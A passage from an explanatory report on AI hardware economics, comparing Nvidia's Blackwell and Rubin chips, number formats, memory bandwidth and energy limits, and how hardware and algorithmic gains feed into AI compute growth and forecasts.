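| FP32, ordinary units | 67 | 130 | 1.9 times | 18% | 0.6 times |
| FP16, matrix units | 990 | 4,000 | 4.0 times | 42% | 1.2 times |
| FP8, matrix units | 2,000 | 17,500 | 8.8 times | 72% | 2.7 times |
| Shortest format (FP8, then FP4) | 2,000 | 35,000 | 17.5 times | 105% | 5.3 times |

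The 16-bit speed of Nvidia's chips has kept up with Epoch AI's trend, but their 16-bit speed per watt rose by only about a fifth in four years, when the trend of 40% a year would have nearly quadrupled it. Nvidia appears to have used most of its extra transistors for FP8 and FP4 units. Developers who move to FP4 still see speed double every year, but those who stay with 16-bit numbers get a chip that, after four years, is four times as fast and draws over three times the power.

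Epoch AI now estimates that the average dollar spent on AI chips bought 49% more performance each year from 2023 to the end of 2025, with a plausible range of 36% to 66%. It multiplies each chip's peak speed by the number of bits in the number format, so doing twice as many operations on numbers half as long does not count as a gain. It also weights each chip by how much customers spent on it. The GB300, a late Blackwell GPU, costs about 5.5 times what the P100 cost in 2016 and has roughly 200 times its performance on this measure, or 37 times the performance per dollar.

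In this series, performance per dollar rose only 6% a year until mid-2024, then roughly doubled each year as buyers moved to Blackwell. A three-year trend that includes one such change is a weak guide to the next three years. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, a dashboard updated in November 2026, still gives 49%.

### Blackwell against Rubin

Nvidia sells both Blackwell and Rubin in racks of 72 GPUs. The first Blackwell rack was the GB200, followed by the faster GB300, and the Rubin rack is the Vera Rubin NVL72. When Nvidia announced Rubin, it claimed five times Blackwell's speed for inference in FP4, with 50,000 trillion operations per second against 10,000 trillion. The Rubin figure counts operations that the chip skips because they involve zeros. The Blackwell figure appears not to, since Dally gives 20,000 trillion for that generation with skipped operations included. Rubin is 2.5 times as fast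 as Blackwell if both figures include them and 3.5 times as fast if neither does. Nvidia has also lowered Rubin's stated memory speed, from 22 terabytes per second (TB/s) at launch to 19.2 TB/s in its current specifications.

The best measurements come from MLPerf, tests run under common rules by the industry consortium MLCommons. Its training tests time how long a system takes to bring a model to a fixed quality. In the November 2026 round, NVIDIA (2026) reported that Rubin was 1.4 to 2 times as fast per GPU as the GB300 on seven tests. The largest gain was on DeepSeek-V3, an open language model with 671 billion weights. Training it took 4.14 minutes on 1,024 Rubin GPUs and 8.03 minutes on 1,024 GB300 GPUs. For inference, NVIDIA's *MLPerf Benchmarks* gives a gain of up to 3.7 times, and Hardwareluxx gives NVIDIA's range as 2.5 to 3.7 times.

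Rubin also has a higher rated power than the GB300, at 2,300 watts compared with 1,400, and it costs more. Ibarra and colleagues estimate that an owner pays $3.57 an hour for each Rubin GPU and $2.36 for each GB300, including the building and electricity. Dividing the MLPerf gains by the power and cost ratios gives a rough estimate of the gains per watt and per dollar.

| MLPerf result, Rubin against GB300 | Per GPU | Per watt of rated GPU power | Per dollar of ownership |
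|---|---|---|---|
| Training, range over seven tests | 1.4 to 2.0 times | 0.9 to 1.2 times | 0.9 to 1.3 times |
| Inference | 2.5 to 3.7 times | 1.5 to 2.3 times | 1.7 to 2.4 times |

On these figures, someone who already trains models on the GB300 gains little per dollar or per joule from moving to Rubin. The calculation is crude because chips don't always draw their rated power, and the racks contain much besides GPUs.

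Software will probably improve Rubin's results. Hardwareluxx's *MLPerf Training v6.1* reports gains of 20% to 85%, depending on the test, from better software on unchanged Nvidia hardware. Dally showed that software made the A100 up to 2.5 times as fast over two and a half years.

The larger claims usually use an older chip as the baseline. Nvidia projects that Rubin can train a very large model with a quarter of the GPUs that the GB200 would need. The closest measurement is from CoreWeave, a cloud company that rents out GPUs. It trained DeepSeek-V3 on 256 Rubin GPUs 2.7 times as fast as on 256 GB200 GPUs, a ratio it calculated itself from published results.

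CoreWeave also published a measurement in which Rubin produced 10 times as many tokens per megawatt as Blackwell, using DeepSeek R1. Ibarra and colleagues, who had not verified the data, found that the factor of 10 holds only at about 150 tokens a second per user, and only against the GB200 with its 2025 software. Against the GB300 with July 2026 software, Rubin produces about twice as many tokens per megawatt at speeds up to 100 tokens a second per user, and about four times as many at 200. The gap grows with speed because fast replies require small batches, which leave the chip waiting for data from memory. The older chips cannot reach some speeds at all, so the ratio can become arbitrarily large near their limits.

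This also explains how a gain can exceed every ratio in the specifications. vLLM (2026), a post written with Nvidia by the developers of a widely used inference program, reports that Rubin has 7.8 times the GB200's throughput per GPU on a test with AI agents, although it has only 2.4 times the memory bandwidth. Koparkar (2026), in *NVIDIA Sweeps MLPerf Training and Endpoints as Vera Rubin Debuts*, claims over 10 times the throughput per watt on agent work. The underlying result compares Rubin with the GB300 on one large model, and ServerNews, a Russian technology site, describes it as preliminary and awaiting confirmation from MLCommons. Hardwareluxx notes that Nvidia had earlier spoken of a threefold gain per watt over the GB300, and later of 67 times the throughput on agent work.

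### How few bits are enough?

Shorter formats save compute but lower the model's quality. Kumar, Ankner and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Precision*, fitted this trade-off to more than 465 training runs with models of up to 1.7 billion weights. They found that training in a shorter format acts like training a model with fewer weights, so a developer can compensate with a larger model, which uses up some of the saving. If the compute an operation needs is proportional to its number of bits, the best choice in their fits is about 7 or 8 bits. Below 4 bits, the model has to grow so much that the shorter format is no longer worthwhile.

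Developers often train a model in a number format with many bits, then round the finished weights to a format with fewer bits for inference. Kumar and colleagues found that this rounding does more damage when a model has seen more data for its size, presumably because each weight then holds more information. Past some point, additional training data makes the rounded model worse. Progress in training can therefore raise the number of bits that inference needs, though Kumar and colleagues tested small models and rounding methods have improved since.

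Hardware designers are now trying to lose less accuracy with the same number of bits. Dally compared three 4-bit formats by their largest rounding error. Whole numbers can be off by 33%, since 1.5 has to become 1 or 2. A floating-point format reduces this to 13%, and a logarithmic one, in which neighbouring values differ by a constant ratio, reduces it to 9%. Logarithms turn multiplication into addition, which is easier, but they make addition hard because the chip has to convert the numbers back first. Another method gives each small group of numbers its own scale factor, as Nvidia's current 4-bit format, NVFP4, does for groups of 16.

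Rubin can store and move weights at about 3 bits each. Each block of 512 weights shares a table of eight values, and each weight is stored as a 3-bit position in that table. The table takes 64 bits, or an eighth of a bit per weight, which brings the total to 3.125 bits. The chip looks up each value and then multiplies in FP8, so the arithmetic gets no faster. For a model with 2.8 trillion weights, Ibarra and colleagues calculate that the format cuts storage from about 1,490 gigabytes to 1,090, so the weights fit on four Rubin GPUs instead of six.

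The reduction from 32 bits to 4 cannot be repeated, since only 4 bits remain. Moving all arithmetic to 2 bits would give perhaps another factor of two to four, but evidence from training runs suggests that much of that gain would go to running a larger model.

### Memory and the physics of energy

Epoch AI found that the memory bandwidth of AI chips, the rate at which they read and write their main memory, doubled only about every four years, while their arithmetic speed doubled every 2.3 years. Engineers call this widening gap the memory wall. Since 2022, the gap has narrowed on Nvidia's chips if the number format is held at 16 bits. Bandwidth rose 5.6 times in four years, from 3.4 TB/s on the H100 to 8 TB/s on the B200 and 19.2 TB/s on Rubin, while speed in FP16 rose fourfold.

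When each chip uses its shortest number format, memory bandwidth limits Rubin more than it limited the H100. The H100 can do about 590 FP8 operations in the time it takes to read one FP8 weight from memory, while Rubin can do about 910 FP4 operations per FP4 weight. Each user's token takes two operations per weight, so the H100 needs about 290 simultaneous users to keep its arithmetic units busy, and Rubin needs about 460. With fewer users, memory sets the speed. Rubin can read 11 times as many weights per second as the H100, because it has 5.6 times the bandwidth and its weights are half as long. A small service therefore runs 11 times as fast on Rubin, although Rubin's arithmetic is 17.5 times as fast.

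The physical minimum energy for each operation is very low. Erasing one bit at room temperature must release at least 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules, a bound that Rolf Landauer of IBM derived in 1961. Rubin at its peak uses about 0.066 pJ per FP4 operation, about 23 million times as much. Real transistors cannot get near Landauer's bound, because an operation discards many bits and the chip has to charge wires and overcome electrical noise.

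Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors*, estimated a more realistic limit for today's kind of transistor, about 4.7 × 10¹⁵ FP4 operations per joule. They added up the energy used by switching, wires and leakage. Rubin performs about 1.5 × 10¹³ per joule, so the limit is about 300 times higher. If efficiency improves by 40% a year, chips would reach it in about 17 years. The estimate depends on uncertain guesses about future transistors, and it covers only the processor, leaving out the energy used to read memory.

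Nvidia's researchers have already built a chip that is closer to the limit, a tiny test accelerator made on a 5-nanometre process. Dally reports that it did 95.6 trillion 4-bit operations per joule, about six times Rubin's figure, on matrices in which half the entries were zeros. It reached this by running at 0.46 volts, where its clock ran at 152 MHz, compared with 1,760 MHz at 1.05 volts. At the lower voltage, an owner would need almost 12 times as much silicon to do the same work in the same time. Lower voltage therefore saves energy but raises the cost of hardware, and chip makers have so far mostly chosen speed.

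### Would narrower chips repeat the jump from the CPU?

CPUs spent thousands of times more energy handling an addition than performing it, so GPUs could save a great deal by cutting that overhead. On a current GPU, instruction overhead uses only 16% as much energy as the arithmetic, so a more specialised chip has to get its advantage from memory, networking or price.

Epoch AI estimates that in late 2025 Google's TPU v6e gave 5.9 times the H100's performance per dollar, Amazon's Trainium2 4.4 times and Nvidia's GB300 2.3 times. Part of this gap comes from how the chips are priced. Epoch AI prices the TPU and Trainium at what Google and Amazon pay their manufacturing partners, while the GB300's price includes Nvidia's large profit margin, so an outside customer would see a smaller difference. In MLPerf's training round of November 2026, 8,192 of Google's newer TPU7x chips trained DeepSeek-V3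 in 1.70 minutes and 8,192 GB300 GPUs did so in 1.53. The two designs performed within about 10% of each other per chip, which suggests that neither company can still gain a large technical advantage in ordinary matrix arithmetic.

Groq, a start-up, designed a processor that addresses the memory problem by keeping a model's weights in memory on the chip itself. By Dally's figures, a read from on-chip memory takes about a thirteenth of the energy of a read from main memory. But on-chip memory holds so little that a large model has to be spread over many chips. NVIDIA added a Groq processor to the Rubin platform in March 2026. Tom's Hardware's *Examining Nvidia's 60 exaflop Vera Rubin POD* describes how the processor works alongside the GPUs on decoding, the stage in which a model writes its answer token by token.

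Nvidia projects up to 35 times the throughput per megawatt for models with a trillion weights or more when the two work together. That gain would be similar in scale to the one from moving off the CPU. However, this is the company's own projection, and it applies to services that sell very fast replies at high prices. On-chip memory helps much less for services that run large batches, because they are limited by arithmetic.

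The most specialized AI chips run only one model design. In 2024 the start-up Etched announced Sohu, which can run only transformers, the type of neural network behind nearly all current language models. Etched argues that a GPU uses a small part of its area to multiply matrices, so a chip without the parts that make a GPU flexible could hold many more multipliers. The extra multipliers would help most with large batches, because with small ones they would sit idle until data arrived from memory, as they do on a GPU.

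Thompson and Spanuth's break-even rule also weighs against such chips. A specialised chip has to sell many more units to break even when general-purpose chips improve quickly, and GPU performance per dollar now improves about as fast as CPU performance per dollar did before 2004. A start-up today therefore faces the same problem with GPUs that makers of specialised chips faced with CPUs in the 1990s. Amazon, like Google, avoids most of this problem by filling its own data centres with its chips.

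### The accelerator wall and the hardware lottery

Fuchs and Wentzlaff (2019) argued in *The Accelerator Wall* that specialisation gives a limited return. They divided a chip's performance gain by the gain that better transistors alone would have given, and called the result the chip specialisation return. A value above 1 means that the chip's design also contributed. They studied video decoders, graphics chips, neural networks and Bitcoin miners. The move to dedicated Bitcoin chips gave a huge gain, but later dedicated chips improved mainly because their transistors did. Fuchs and Wentzlaff concluded that accelerators will stop improving soon after transistors do.

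A simple version of their test divides the gain in speed by the gain in transistors to get a return. Transistor counts rose 1.6 times, from 208 billion in Blackwell to 336 billion in Rubin. FP32 speed on the ordinary units also rose 1.6 times, a return of 1. On MLPerf, the return over the GB300 is 0.9 to 1.2 for training and 1.5 to 2.3 for inference. For peak FP4 speed without skipped zeros, the return over the first Blackwell chips is 2.2. Rated power rose about as much as the transistor count, so power per transistor has stopped falling.

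On this evidence, the wall exists for arithmetic in a fixed format, and training is already close to it. Inference has stayed further away because designers could use shorter number formats and faster memory. Fuchs and Wentzlaff's more drastic conclusion has not yet been tested, since transistor counts are still growing.

Hooker (2020) argued in *The Hardware Lottery* that a research idea can win because it suits the hardware and software of its time, even if other ideas are better. Her main example of an idea held back in this way was neural networks. Researchers had the key training methods by the 1980s, but had to wait for GPUs to make them practical. Specialised chips strengthen this effect, because ideas that don't fit them become more expensive to try.

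Some later developments support her argument. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia details Rubin architectural optimizations for inference* lists circuits that suit current model designs, such as units that compute softmax, a step in every transformer, up to four times as fast as Blackwell's. Rubin also handles addresses faster for mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their weights for each token. Software also favors popular models. Programmers had to rewrite their low-level GPU code for Blackwell, and Ibarra and colleagues expect another rewrite for Feynman, the generation after Rubin. Programmers will presumably start with the operations that popular models use.

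Skipping multiplications by zero did not become popular even though chips supported it, and mixture-of-experts models spread before Nvidia had circuits for them. Nvidia's researchers have built Hymba, which combines the transformer with a design that needs less computation to process long texts, and Dally presented it as a promising direction. New designs can succeed if they still rely mostly on large matrix multiplications.

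Methods that cannot use a chip's matrix units or short number formats are at a steeply growing disadvantage. The H100 does FP8 matrix work about 30 times as fast as FP32 work on its ordinary units. On Rubin the ratio is about 135 for FP8 and 270 for FP4. To match the speed of a transformer running in FP4 on Rubin, such a method would have to reach the same result with 270 times fewer operations.

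## Does better hardware reduce the compute that a model needs?

Faster chips make each operation quicker and cheaper, but they do not change the number of operations it takes to train a given model by a given method. That number falls when researchers find a better method, such as a network design that learns more from each example. People often confuse better chips with better methods because both make AI cheaper, and because chips influence which methods researchers choose. As operations have become cheaper, training runs have become much larger.

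### One training run, two kinds of improvement

The compute of a training run is the product of four quantities:

training compute = number of chips × peak FLOP/s per chip × utilisation × running time

A developer who buys chips of twice the speed can use half as many, or finish in half the time. The total stays the same unless the model, the data or the method changes. To allow for better methods, analysts use a second formula:

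effective compute = training compute × algorithmic efficiency

Algorithmic efficiency is how many times less compute a newer method needs to reach the same result than a method from a chosen base year.

AlexNet, from 2012, makes a good example because its makers published the details. OpenAI's *AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero*, a 2018 analysis that most people cite as "AI and Compute", starts from two GTX 580 gaming cards with a peak of 1.58 trillion FLOP/s each. They ran for about 5.5 days, or 475,200 seconds, and OpenAI assumed a utilisation of 33%:

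2 × 1.58 trillion × 0.33 × 475,200 = 5.0 × 10^17 FLOP

Counting the operations directly, from the network's size and its 90 passes over 1.2 million images, gives nearly the same total.

The OpenAI paper *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (Hernandez and Brown, 2020) reported that, seven years after AlexNet, researchers could match its accuracy with 44 times less compute. The table combines this figure with the peak FP32 speed of an H100, 495 trillion FLOP/s, and keeps utilisation at 33% throughout.

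| | Method of 2012 | Method of 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| Operations needed | 5.0 × 10^17 | 1.1 × 10^16 |
| Time on two GTX 580s | 5.5 days | 3 hours |
| Time on one H100 | 51 minutes | 70 seconds |

The newer chip makes the job about 160 times faster in both columns, but only the newer method changes the number of operations. Hernandez and Brown observed that the two gains multiply, as they do here, and that both are large enough to matter over several years.

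### What the arrival of GPUs did to the trend

From 1959 to 2012, the compute used in well-known training runs doubled about every two years, roughly in line with Moore's law. OpenAI found that from 2012 this compute doubled every 3.4 months, or grew about tenfold a year. It calculated that AlphaGo Zero, the Go-playing program that DeepMind published in 2017, used 300,000 times as much compute as AlexNet.

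| Period | Typical hardware | Compute per run |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2012 | GPUs uncommon in machine learning | Too little for the results in the study |
| 2012–2014 | 1 to 8 GPUs of 1–2 trillion FLOP/s | About 10^17 to 10^19 FLOP |
| 2014–2016 | 10 to 100 GPUs of 5–10 trillion FLOP/s | About 10^19 to 10^21 FLOP |
| 2016–2017 | TPUs, faster links between chips, methods that suit many chips | Larger still |

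Between the second era and the third, compute per run rose about 100 times while the speed of a GPU rose about 5 times. The remaining factor of 20 came from using more chips for longer. OpenAI likewise concluded that custom hardware helped over the whole period, but that growth came mainly from researchers finding ways to use more chips in parallel and being willing to pay for them. Moving from CPUs to GPUs speeds up the work only once, so it could not by itself have sustained tenfold growth every year.

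The 3.4-month doubling time was probably too short. Epoch AI's *Compute trends across three eras of machine learning*, which used about ten times as much data, found a doubling time of about six months. OpenAI's figure for its endpoint, AlphaGo Zero, is also doubtful. Epoch AI now lists that program at 6.5 × 10^20 FLOP, only about 1,400 times AlexNet. Most of AlphaGo Zero's compute went into simulated games that produced its training data, so the two estimates may differ because only one includes those games. Compute for some training runs did grow as fast as OpenAI said, though. Epoch AI lists Google's 2016 translation system at 6.6 × 10^21 FLOP, 14,000 times AlexNet after only four years.

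Growth at the frontier, meaning the ten largest models at any time, then slowed. Epoch AI estimates that it averaged 5.3 times a year from 2010 to May 2024, but about 4.2 times a year after 2018. Its tentative explanation is a "compute overhang". Until about 2018, researchers ran experiments that used less compute than they could have bought, so they could scale up quickly by buying more. Above roughly 10^22 FLOP, they needed large dedicated clusters, which take longer to pay for and build. Epoch AI is not confident in this account, and the date of the slowdown depends on which models are included. If the account is right, GPUs raised the growth rate for several years by opening a gap between the compute researchers were using and what they could afford.

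### More chips, longer runs, faster chips

Epoch AI now estimates that the training compute of frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, doubling every 5.2 months. To see where the growth came from, it fitted separate trends to the terms of the training-compute formula for frontier models since 2018.

| Term | Growth per year | Share of the growth |
|---|---|---|
| Number of chips | 1.69 times | About 40% |
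| Length of the run | 1.53 times | About 33% |
| Speed per chip | 1.41 times | About 27% |

The shares come from the logarithms of the growth rates, since the terms multiply. The three rates multiply to 3.6, less than the 4.2 that Epoch AI measured directly for compute, because some models lack data on at least one term. For models with data on all three terms, the product grew by a factor of 4.3 a year. Utilisation seems to have risen by a factor of about 1.1 a year, but Epoch AI had figures for only 22 models and left it out.

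The number of chips grew fastest. According to Rahman's *AI training cluster sizes increased by more than 20x since 2016*, Google used 800 GPUs for a network in 2016, and Meta used 16,384 H100s for its language model Llama 3.1 405B in 2024.

Compute also equals dollars spent times operations per dollar, and dividing the growth that way gives hardware a similar, slightly smaller share. Epoch AI estimates that the cost of a frontier training run grows 3.5-fold a year. If compute grows 5-fold a year, each dollar buys about 1.43 times as much compute as it did the year before. This 43% gain is between the two annual rates Epoch AI has published for improvement in chip price-performance, 30% and 49%. Higher spending then accounts for 78% of the growth in compute and cheaper operations for 22%. Over six years, higher spending would multiply compute by about 1,800 and cheaper operations would multiply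 it by about 8.5.

The two splits describe the same growth. More chips and longer runs cost money, and so does some of the extra speed per chip, because faster chips have higher prices. The split by money is rough because the cost and compute trends may be based on different sets of models. It also doesn't show how much developers would have spent if operations had not become cheaper.

Lengthening training runs cannot keep increasing compute for much longer. Epoch AI argues that runs of more than about nine months are not worthwhile, and expects frontier runs to reach that length around 2027, with a range of 2025 to 2029. After that, developers would need to add chips faster to keep compute growing at the same rate.

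### Where chips and methods overlap

The formulas treat a FLOP as a fixed unit of work, although an operation on shorter numbers does less work. An H100's matrix units double their speed each time the number format is halved in length, so their speed multiplied by the number of bits is the same in FP32, FP16 and FP8.

Suppose a developer moves a training run of 10^25 FLOP from FP16 to FP8, and has to enlarge the model to make up for the coarser rounding, which adds 30% more operations. The run now needs more compute, 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP, but takes 35% less time on H100s. Epoch AI's measure, which multiplies operations by the number of bits in the format, also falls by 35%. It would understate the saving on Rubin, where extra FP8 units mean that the same change would cut chip time by about 70%. A FLOP count is therefore safest for comparing runs in the same format.

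The usefulness of several methods also depends on the hardware. Low-precision training, for example, keeps a few sensitive calculations in a longer format and rescales numbers that would otherwise round to zero. It saves a lot of time on chips with fast FP16 or FP8 units and little on chips without them.

FlashAttention, which researchers at Stanford and the University at Buffalo introduced in 2022, speeds up attention, the step in which a transformer compares each token with the others. It divides the calculation into blocks that fit in the GPU's small on-chip memory, so the chip reads main memory less often. The number of operations hardly changes, so the gain counts as higher utilisation in the training-compute formula. A study that measured only the time or cost of a result would count it as an algorithmic improvement.

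Mixture-of-experts models reduce the number of operations, but the chips must still hold all the weights and exchange data quickly, so the saving depends on memory and networking. Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) found in *The Price of Progress* that among openly available models, mixture-of-experts designs were often the cheapest way to reach middling and high scores on a science test, while ordinary designs were cheaper at the lowest scores. They suggest that each group of weights must be large enough to be useful, and that sending tokens to the right group adds overhead that outweighs the savings in small models. They also warn that the mixture-of-experts models in their sample tend to be newer and may have other advantages.

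Some methods save more compute the larger the run. Before transformers, most language models were LSTMs (long short-term memory networks), which read text one word at a time. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) trained both kinds at a range of sizes and compared the compute each needed to reach the same prediction error. The transformer needed about 8 times less compute than the LSTM to reach an easy target, and 29 times less to reach a harder one. Extrapolating their curves to the compute levels of 2017 gives a saving of about 77 times.

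*Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (2024), by Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, estimated that algorithmic efficiency improved 22,000 times from 2012 to 2023. To explain this estimate, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues removed the best-known improvements from a small transformer one at a time, and could account for a gain of less than 10 times. Adding improvements that they did not test themselves brought the total to less than 100 times. Extending their curves to the compute of 2023 raised it to 3,360 times. On a logarithmic scale, 88% of that gain came from the move from LSTMs to transformers and a new rule for dividing extra compute between a bigger model and more data, both of which matter more at larger scale.

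If that is right, better hardware does reduce the compute needed for a given result, but indirectly. Cheaper operations make large runs affordable, and the transformer's advantage over older designs is greater in large runs. The main weakness is the extrapolation from small models. The transformers in these experiments had at most 29 million weights, about 6,000 times fewer than GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model. The gap between the curves could narrow or widen as models grow to that size.

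### Separating the causes of falling prices

Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues tried to separate the effects of hardware and algorithms using the price of running trained models. They multiplied the lowest available token prices from April 2024 to November 2025 by the number of tokens each model used on three tests, GPQA-Diamond (graduate-level science questions), OTIS Mock AIME (competition mathematics) and SWE-bench Verified (repairing real software faults). They then estimated how fast the price of reaching a given score fell.

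Among models that no earlier model had beaten on both score and price, the price fell by a factor of 5.3 a year on the science test, 11.7 on the mathematics test and 4.7 on the software test. The software estimate uses 13 data points, and its 90% interval runs from 0.7 to 32. This includes 1, which would mean that the price did not fall.

The next step is to use only open-weight models, whose weights are free to download. Any company can run them, so competition should keep their prices close to the cost of the computing. Using only these models therefore removes most of the effect of shrinking profit margins. Dividing by the yearly gain in hardware price-performance then leaves a remainder that Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues interpret as algorithmic progress.

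| Yearly fall in the price of a fixed score | Science | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|
| All models, unbeaten only | 5.3 times | 11.7 times |
| Open-weight, unbeaten only | 4.6 times | 4.7 times |
| The same, after dividing out hardware | 3.2 times | 3.3 times |
| 90% interval for the row above | 1.5 to 6.8 | 1.4 to 7.9 |
| All open-weight models, after dividing out hardware | 0.85 times | 1.9 times |

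The headline figure of about three times a year comes from the third row and does not depend much on the hardware figure. Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues cite an Epoch AI trend of 30% more performance per dollar each year, which would mean dividing by 1.3. They treat it as a 30% fall in cost and divide by 1.43. Dividing by 1.3 instead leaves 3.5 to 3.6 times a year, and dividing by Epoch AI's more recent figure of 1.49 leaves about 3.1.

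The choice of models has a much larger effect. With every open-weight model included, the science estimate falls below 1, meaning that prices for a given score fell more slowly than hardware costs. Restricting the sample to unbeaten models builds in some price decline, because a new model with the same score as an older one can enter only if it is cheaper. The restricted sample is right for someone who always picks the best offer, but it overstates the progress of a typical model. Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues add that developers of the other models may have been aiming for speed or for skills that these tests don't measure.

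The remainder also includes more than algorithms in the ordinary sense. Better use of each chip lowers the price of a token but doesn't appear in a trend of hardware price-performance. The same is true of shorter number formats, unless the trend counts the faster formats. If providers had halved their costs once during these 19 months by moving to a shorter format, that alone would account for a factor of about 1.5 a year, and the 3.2 would drop to about 2.1. How much providers saved in this way is unknown.

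The cost of reaching a given score fell, but the cost of running the leading model on these tests rose by a factor of 3 to 18 each year, because leading models grew larger and wrote longer chains of reasoning before answering. Among the unbeaten models, the yearly rate of improvement on the science test was roughly half as high when the cost of the test was held constant. The effect was smaller on mathematics and software, perhaps because developers improved those skills through extra training, which does not by itself make a model more expensive to run.

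### Do other estimates agree on three times a year?

Most other estimates concern training. The table converts them to yearly rates where their authors gave totals.

| Source | What became cheaper | Period | Gain per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hernandez and Brown | Training to AlexNet's accuracy | 2012–2019 | 1.7 times |
| Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues | Training a language model to a fixed quality | 2012–2023 | 2.5 times |
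| Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, small runs only | The same | 2012–2023 | Under 1.5 times |
| Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues | Running an open-weight model at a fixed score | 2024–2025 | 3.2 to 3.3 times |

Faster gains have occurred over short periods. OpenAI reported that the transformer surpassed a translation system from three years earlier with 61 times less training compute, and that AlphaZero matched AlphaGo Zero one year later with 8 times less. Both gains involved a major new method, so they are poor guides to an average year.

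*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) gives a higher estimate. It combines 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 tests into one scale of capability, and estimates that the training compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of about 6 each year. The range is 1 to 50, which includes every training estimate in the table. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives a factor of 2 to 6, and the June 2024 version of Epoch AI's *Machine Learning Trends* gave a gain equivalent to doubling compute every 5 to 14 months, or a factor of 1.8 to 5.3 each year.

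Some estimates may be too high because models that used more compute also tended to use newer methods. Whitfill argued in 2025 that correcting for this would cut the 22,000-fold total by about a factor of ten, which lowers the yearly rate from 2.5 times to 2.0 times. Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues also compare their result with a measured 3.1-fold gain in energy efficiency at fixed hardware from 2023 to 2025. If that gain took two years, it is only about 1.8 times a year.

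Three times a year is therefore a reasonable central figure, but the agreement between the training and inference estimates supports it less than it appears to. A developer can train a small model on the answers of a large one, which lowers the price of running a model at a given score but not the compute originally used to reach that score.

If better methods make training three times as efficient each year and training compute grows fivefold, effective compute grows about 15-fold a year. If the yearly efficiency gain is twofold or sixfold instead, effective compute grows 10-fold or 30-fold. In the central case, extra spending accounts for about 46% of the growth on a logarithmic scale, better methods for 41% and cheaper operations for 13%. This split counts the contribution of better chips only as a lower price per operation. If the transformer's advantage grows with the size of the training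 run, as experiments on small models suggest, part of the 41% also depended on the hardware and spending that made large runs possible.

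## How do forecasts of AI compute use hardware trends, and how have they fared?

Forecasts of AI compute usually multiply two growth rates, one for how much chips improve each year and one for how many more of them companies buy. Forecasters tend to take the rate of chip improvement from past trends and spend most of their effort on the number of chips. Three well-known forecasts, from 2020, 2024 and 2025, assumed chips would improve by roughly 30% to 35% a year, and by most measures chips have improved at least that fast. The forecasters did worse on spending and production, which have mostly grown faster than they assumed.

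### What an H100-equivalent counts

Analysts add up chips of different makes by converting them into H100-equivalents. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*, a database of the main chip companies' sales, divides each chip's peak speed in 8-bit arithmetic by the H100's. Google's seventh-generation TPU does about 2.3 times as many 8-bit operations per second as the H100, so a million of them count as about 2.3 million H100-equivalents. Epoch AI chose 8-bit numbers because developers now use them widely, and argues that the choice rarely matters because most chips run twice as fast when the numbers are half as long.

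Rubin is an exception because it has many extra units for short number formats. The table shows how many H100s one Rubin GPU is worth on four measures, and gives the same figures for the H200, which is an H100 with larger and faster memory. Rubin's last figure uses the memory speed in Nvidia's current specifications, 19.2 TB/s. The 22 TB/s that Nvidia announced at launch would raise it to 6.6.

| Measure | H200 | Rubin |
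|---|---|---|
| 16-bit operations | 1 | 4.0 |
| 8-bit operations | 1 | 8.8 |
| Operations in the chip's shortest format | 1 | 17.5 |
| Memory speed | 1.4 | 5.7 |

A million Rubin GPUs are equivalent to 4 million H100s for a developer who trains in 16-bit numbers, but to 8.8 million by Epoch AI's method. Under that method, an H200 counts as one H100 even though it reads memory 1.4 times as fast, and memory speed often limits inference. Amazon's Trainium2 counts as two-thirds of an H100, although it has a similar amount of memory (You, Somala and Edelman, 2025, *AI Chip Sales Documentation*).

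Measuring compute by memory speed instead of arithmetic would cause other errors. *Compute Forecast* (Dean, 2025), the computing supplement to the scenario *AI 2027*, uses memory speed to estimate how many copies of a model a company could run. By that measure, one wafer-sized chip from the start-up Cerebras equals 5,800 H100s. But the chip's fast memory holds only 44 gigabytes, so a large model has to be spread over many chips.

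In November 2026, Epoch AI introduced an index on its *AI chips* page that also covers memory and communication between chips. By that measure, the world's capacity to run AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks in many steps, grew 4.6-fold in a year, while 8-bit compute grew 2.6-fold. H100-equivalents have therefore understated the recent growth in capacity for that kind of inference. Software also affects this capacity. In its test of agent work, Artificial Analysis, a company that benchmarks models and hardware, lets operators reuse stored context and apply other production methods, on the grounds that nobody runs a real service without them.

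### The forecasts of 2020 and 2024

Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, wrote *Forecasting TAI with Biological Anchors* in 2020. TAI stands for transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the economy as much as the industrial revolution did. She estimated how much compute it would take to train such a system, using comparisons with the human brain and with evolution, and then asked when a developer could afford that much:

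affordable compute = dollars spent on the largest training run × FLOP per dollar

Cotra assumed that FLOP per dollar would double every 2.5 years, or rise 32% a year, and slow down later in the century. She assumed that the largest training run would cost about $1 billion by 2025, with spending then doubling every two years until it reached about 1% of US output. She also expected better methods to halve the compute needed every two to three and a half years. If they halve it every 2.5 years, the three trends together put a tenfold larger compute requirement within reach every 2.6 years. If chips stopped improving, each tenfold step would take 3.7 years. Her median date for transformative AI was around 2050.

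Her assumption about chips has held up, since it is just above Epoch AI's long-run rate of 30% a year and well below its recent rate of 49%. Her assumption that spending would double every two years after 2025 looks much too low. That is growth of 41% a year, while the cost of frontier training runs has been growing 3.5-fold a year.

In *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?* (2024), Sevilla, Besiroglu and colleagues at Epoch AI asked whether shortages of power, chips or data, or communication delays between chips, would stop training compute from growing about fourfold a year. They concluded that a training run of 2 × 10^29 FLOP would probably be feasible by 2030. That is about 5,000 times the compute used to train Meta's Llama 3.1 405B. The chips and supporting equipment for that model drew about 27 megawatts.

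Hardware enters their forecast mainly through electricity. They assumed that chips would do four times as many operations per joule by 2030 (about 28% more each year), that a switch from 16-bit to 8-bit numbers would double this, and that runs would last three times as long. Together these cut the power needed by a factor of 24:

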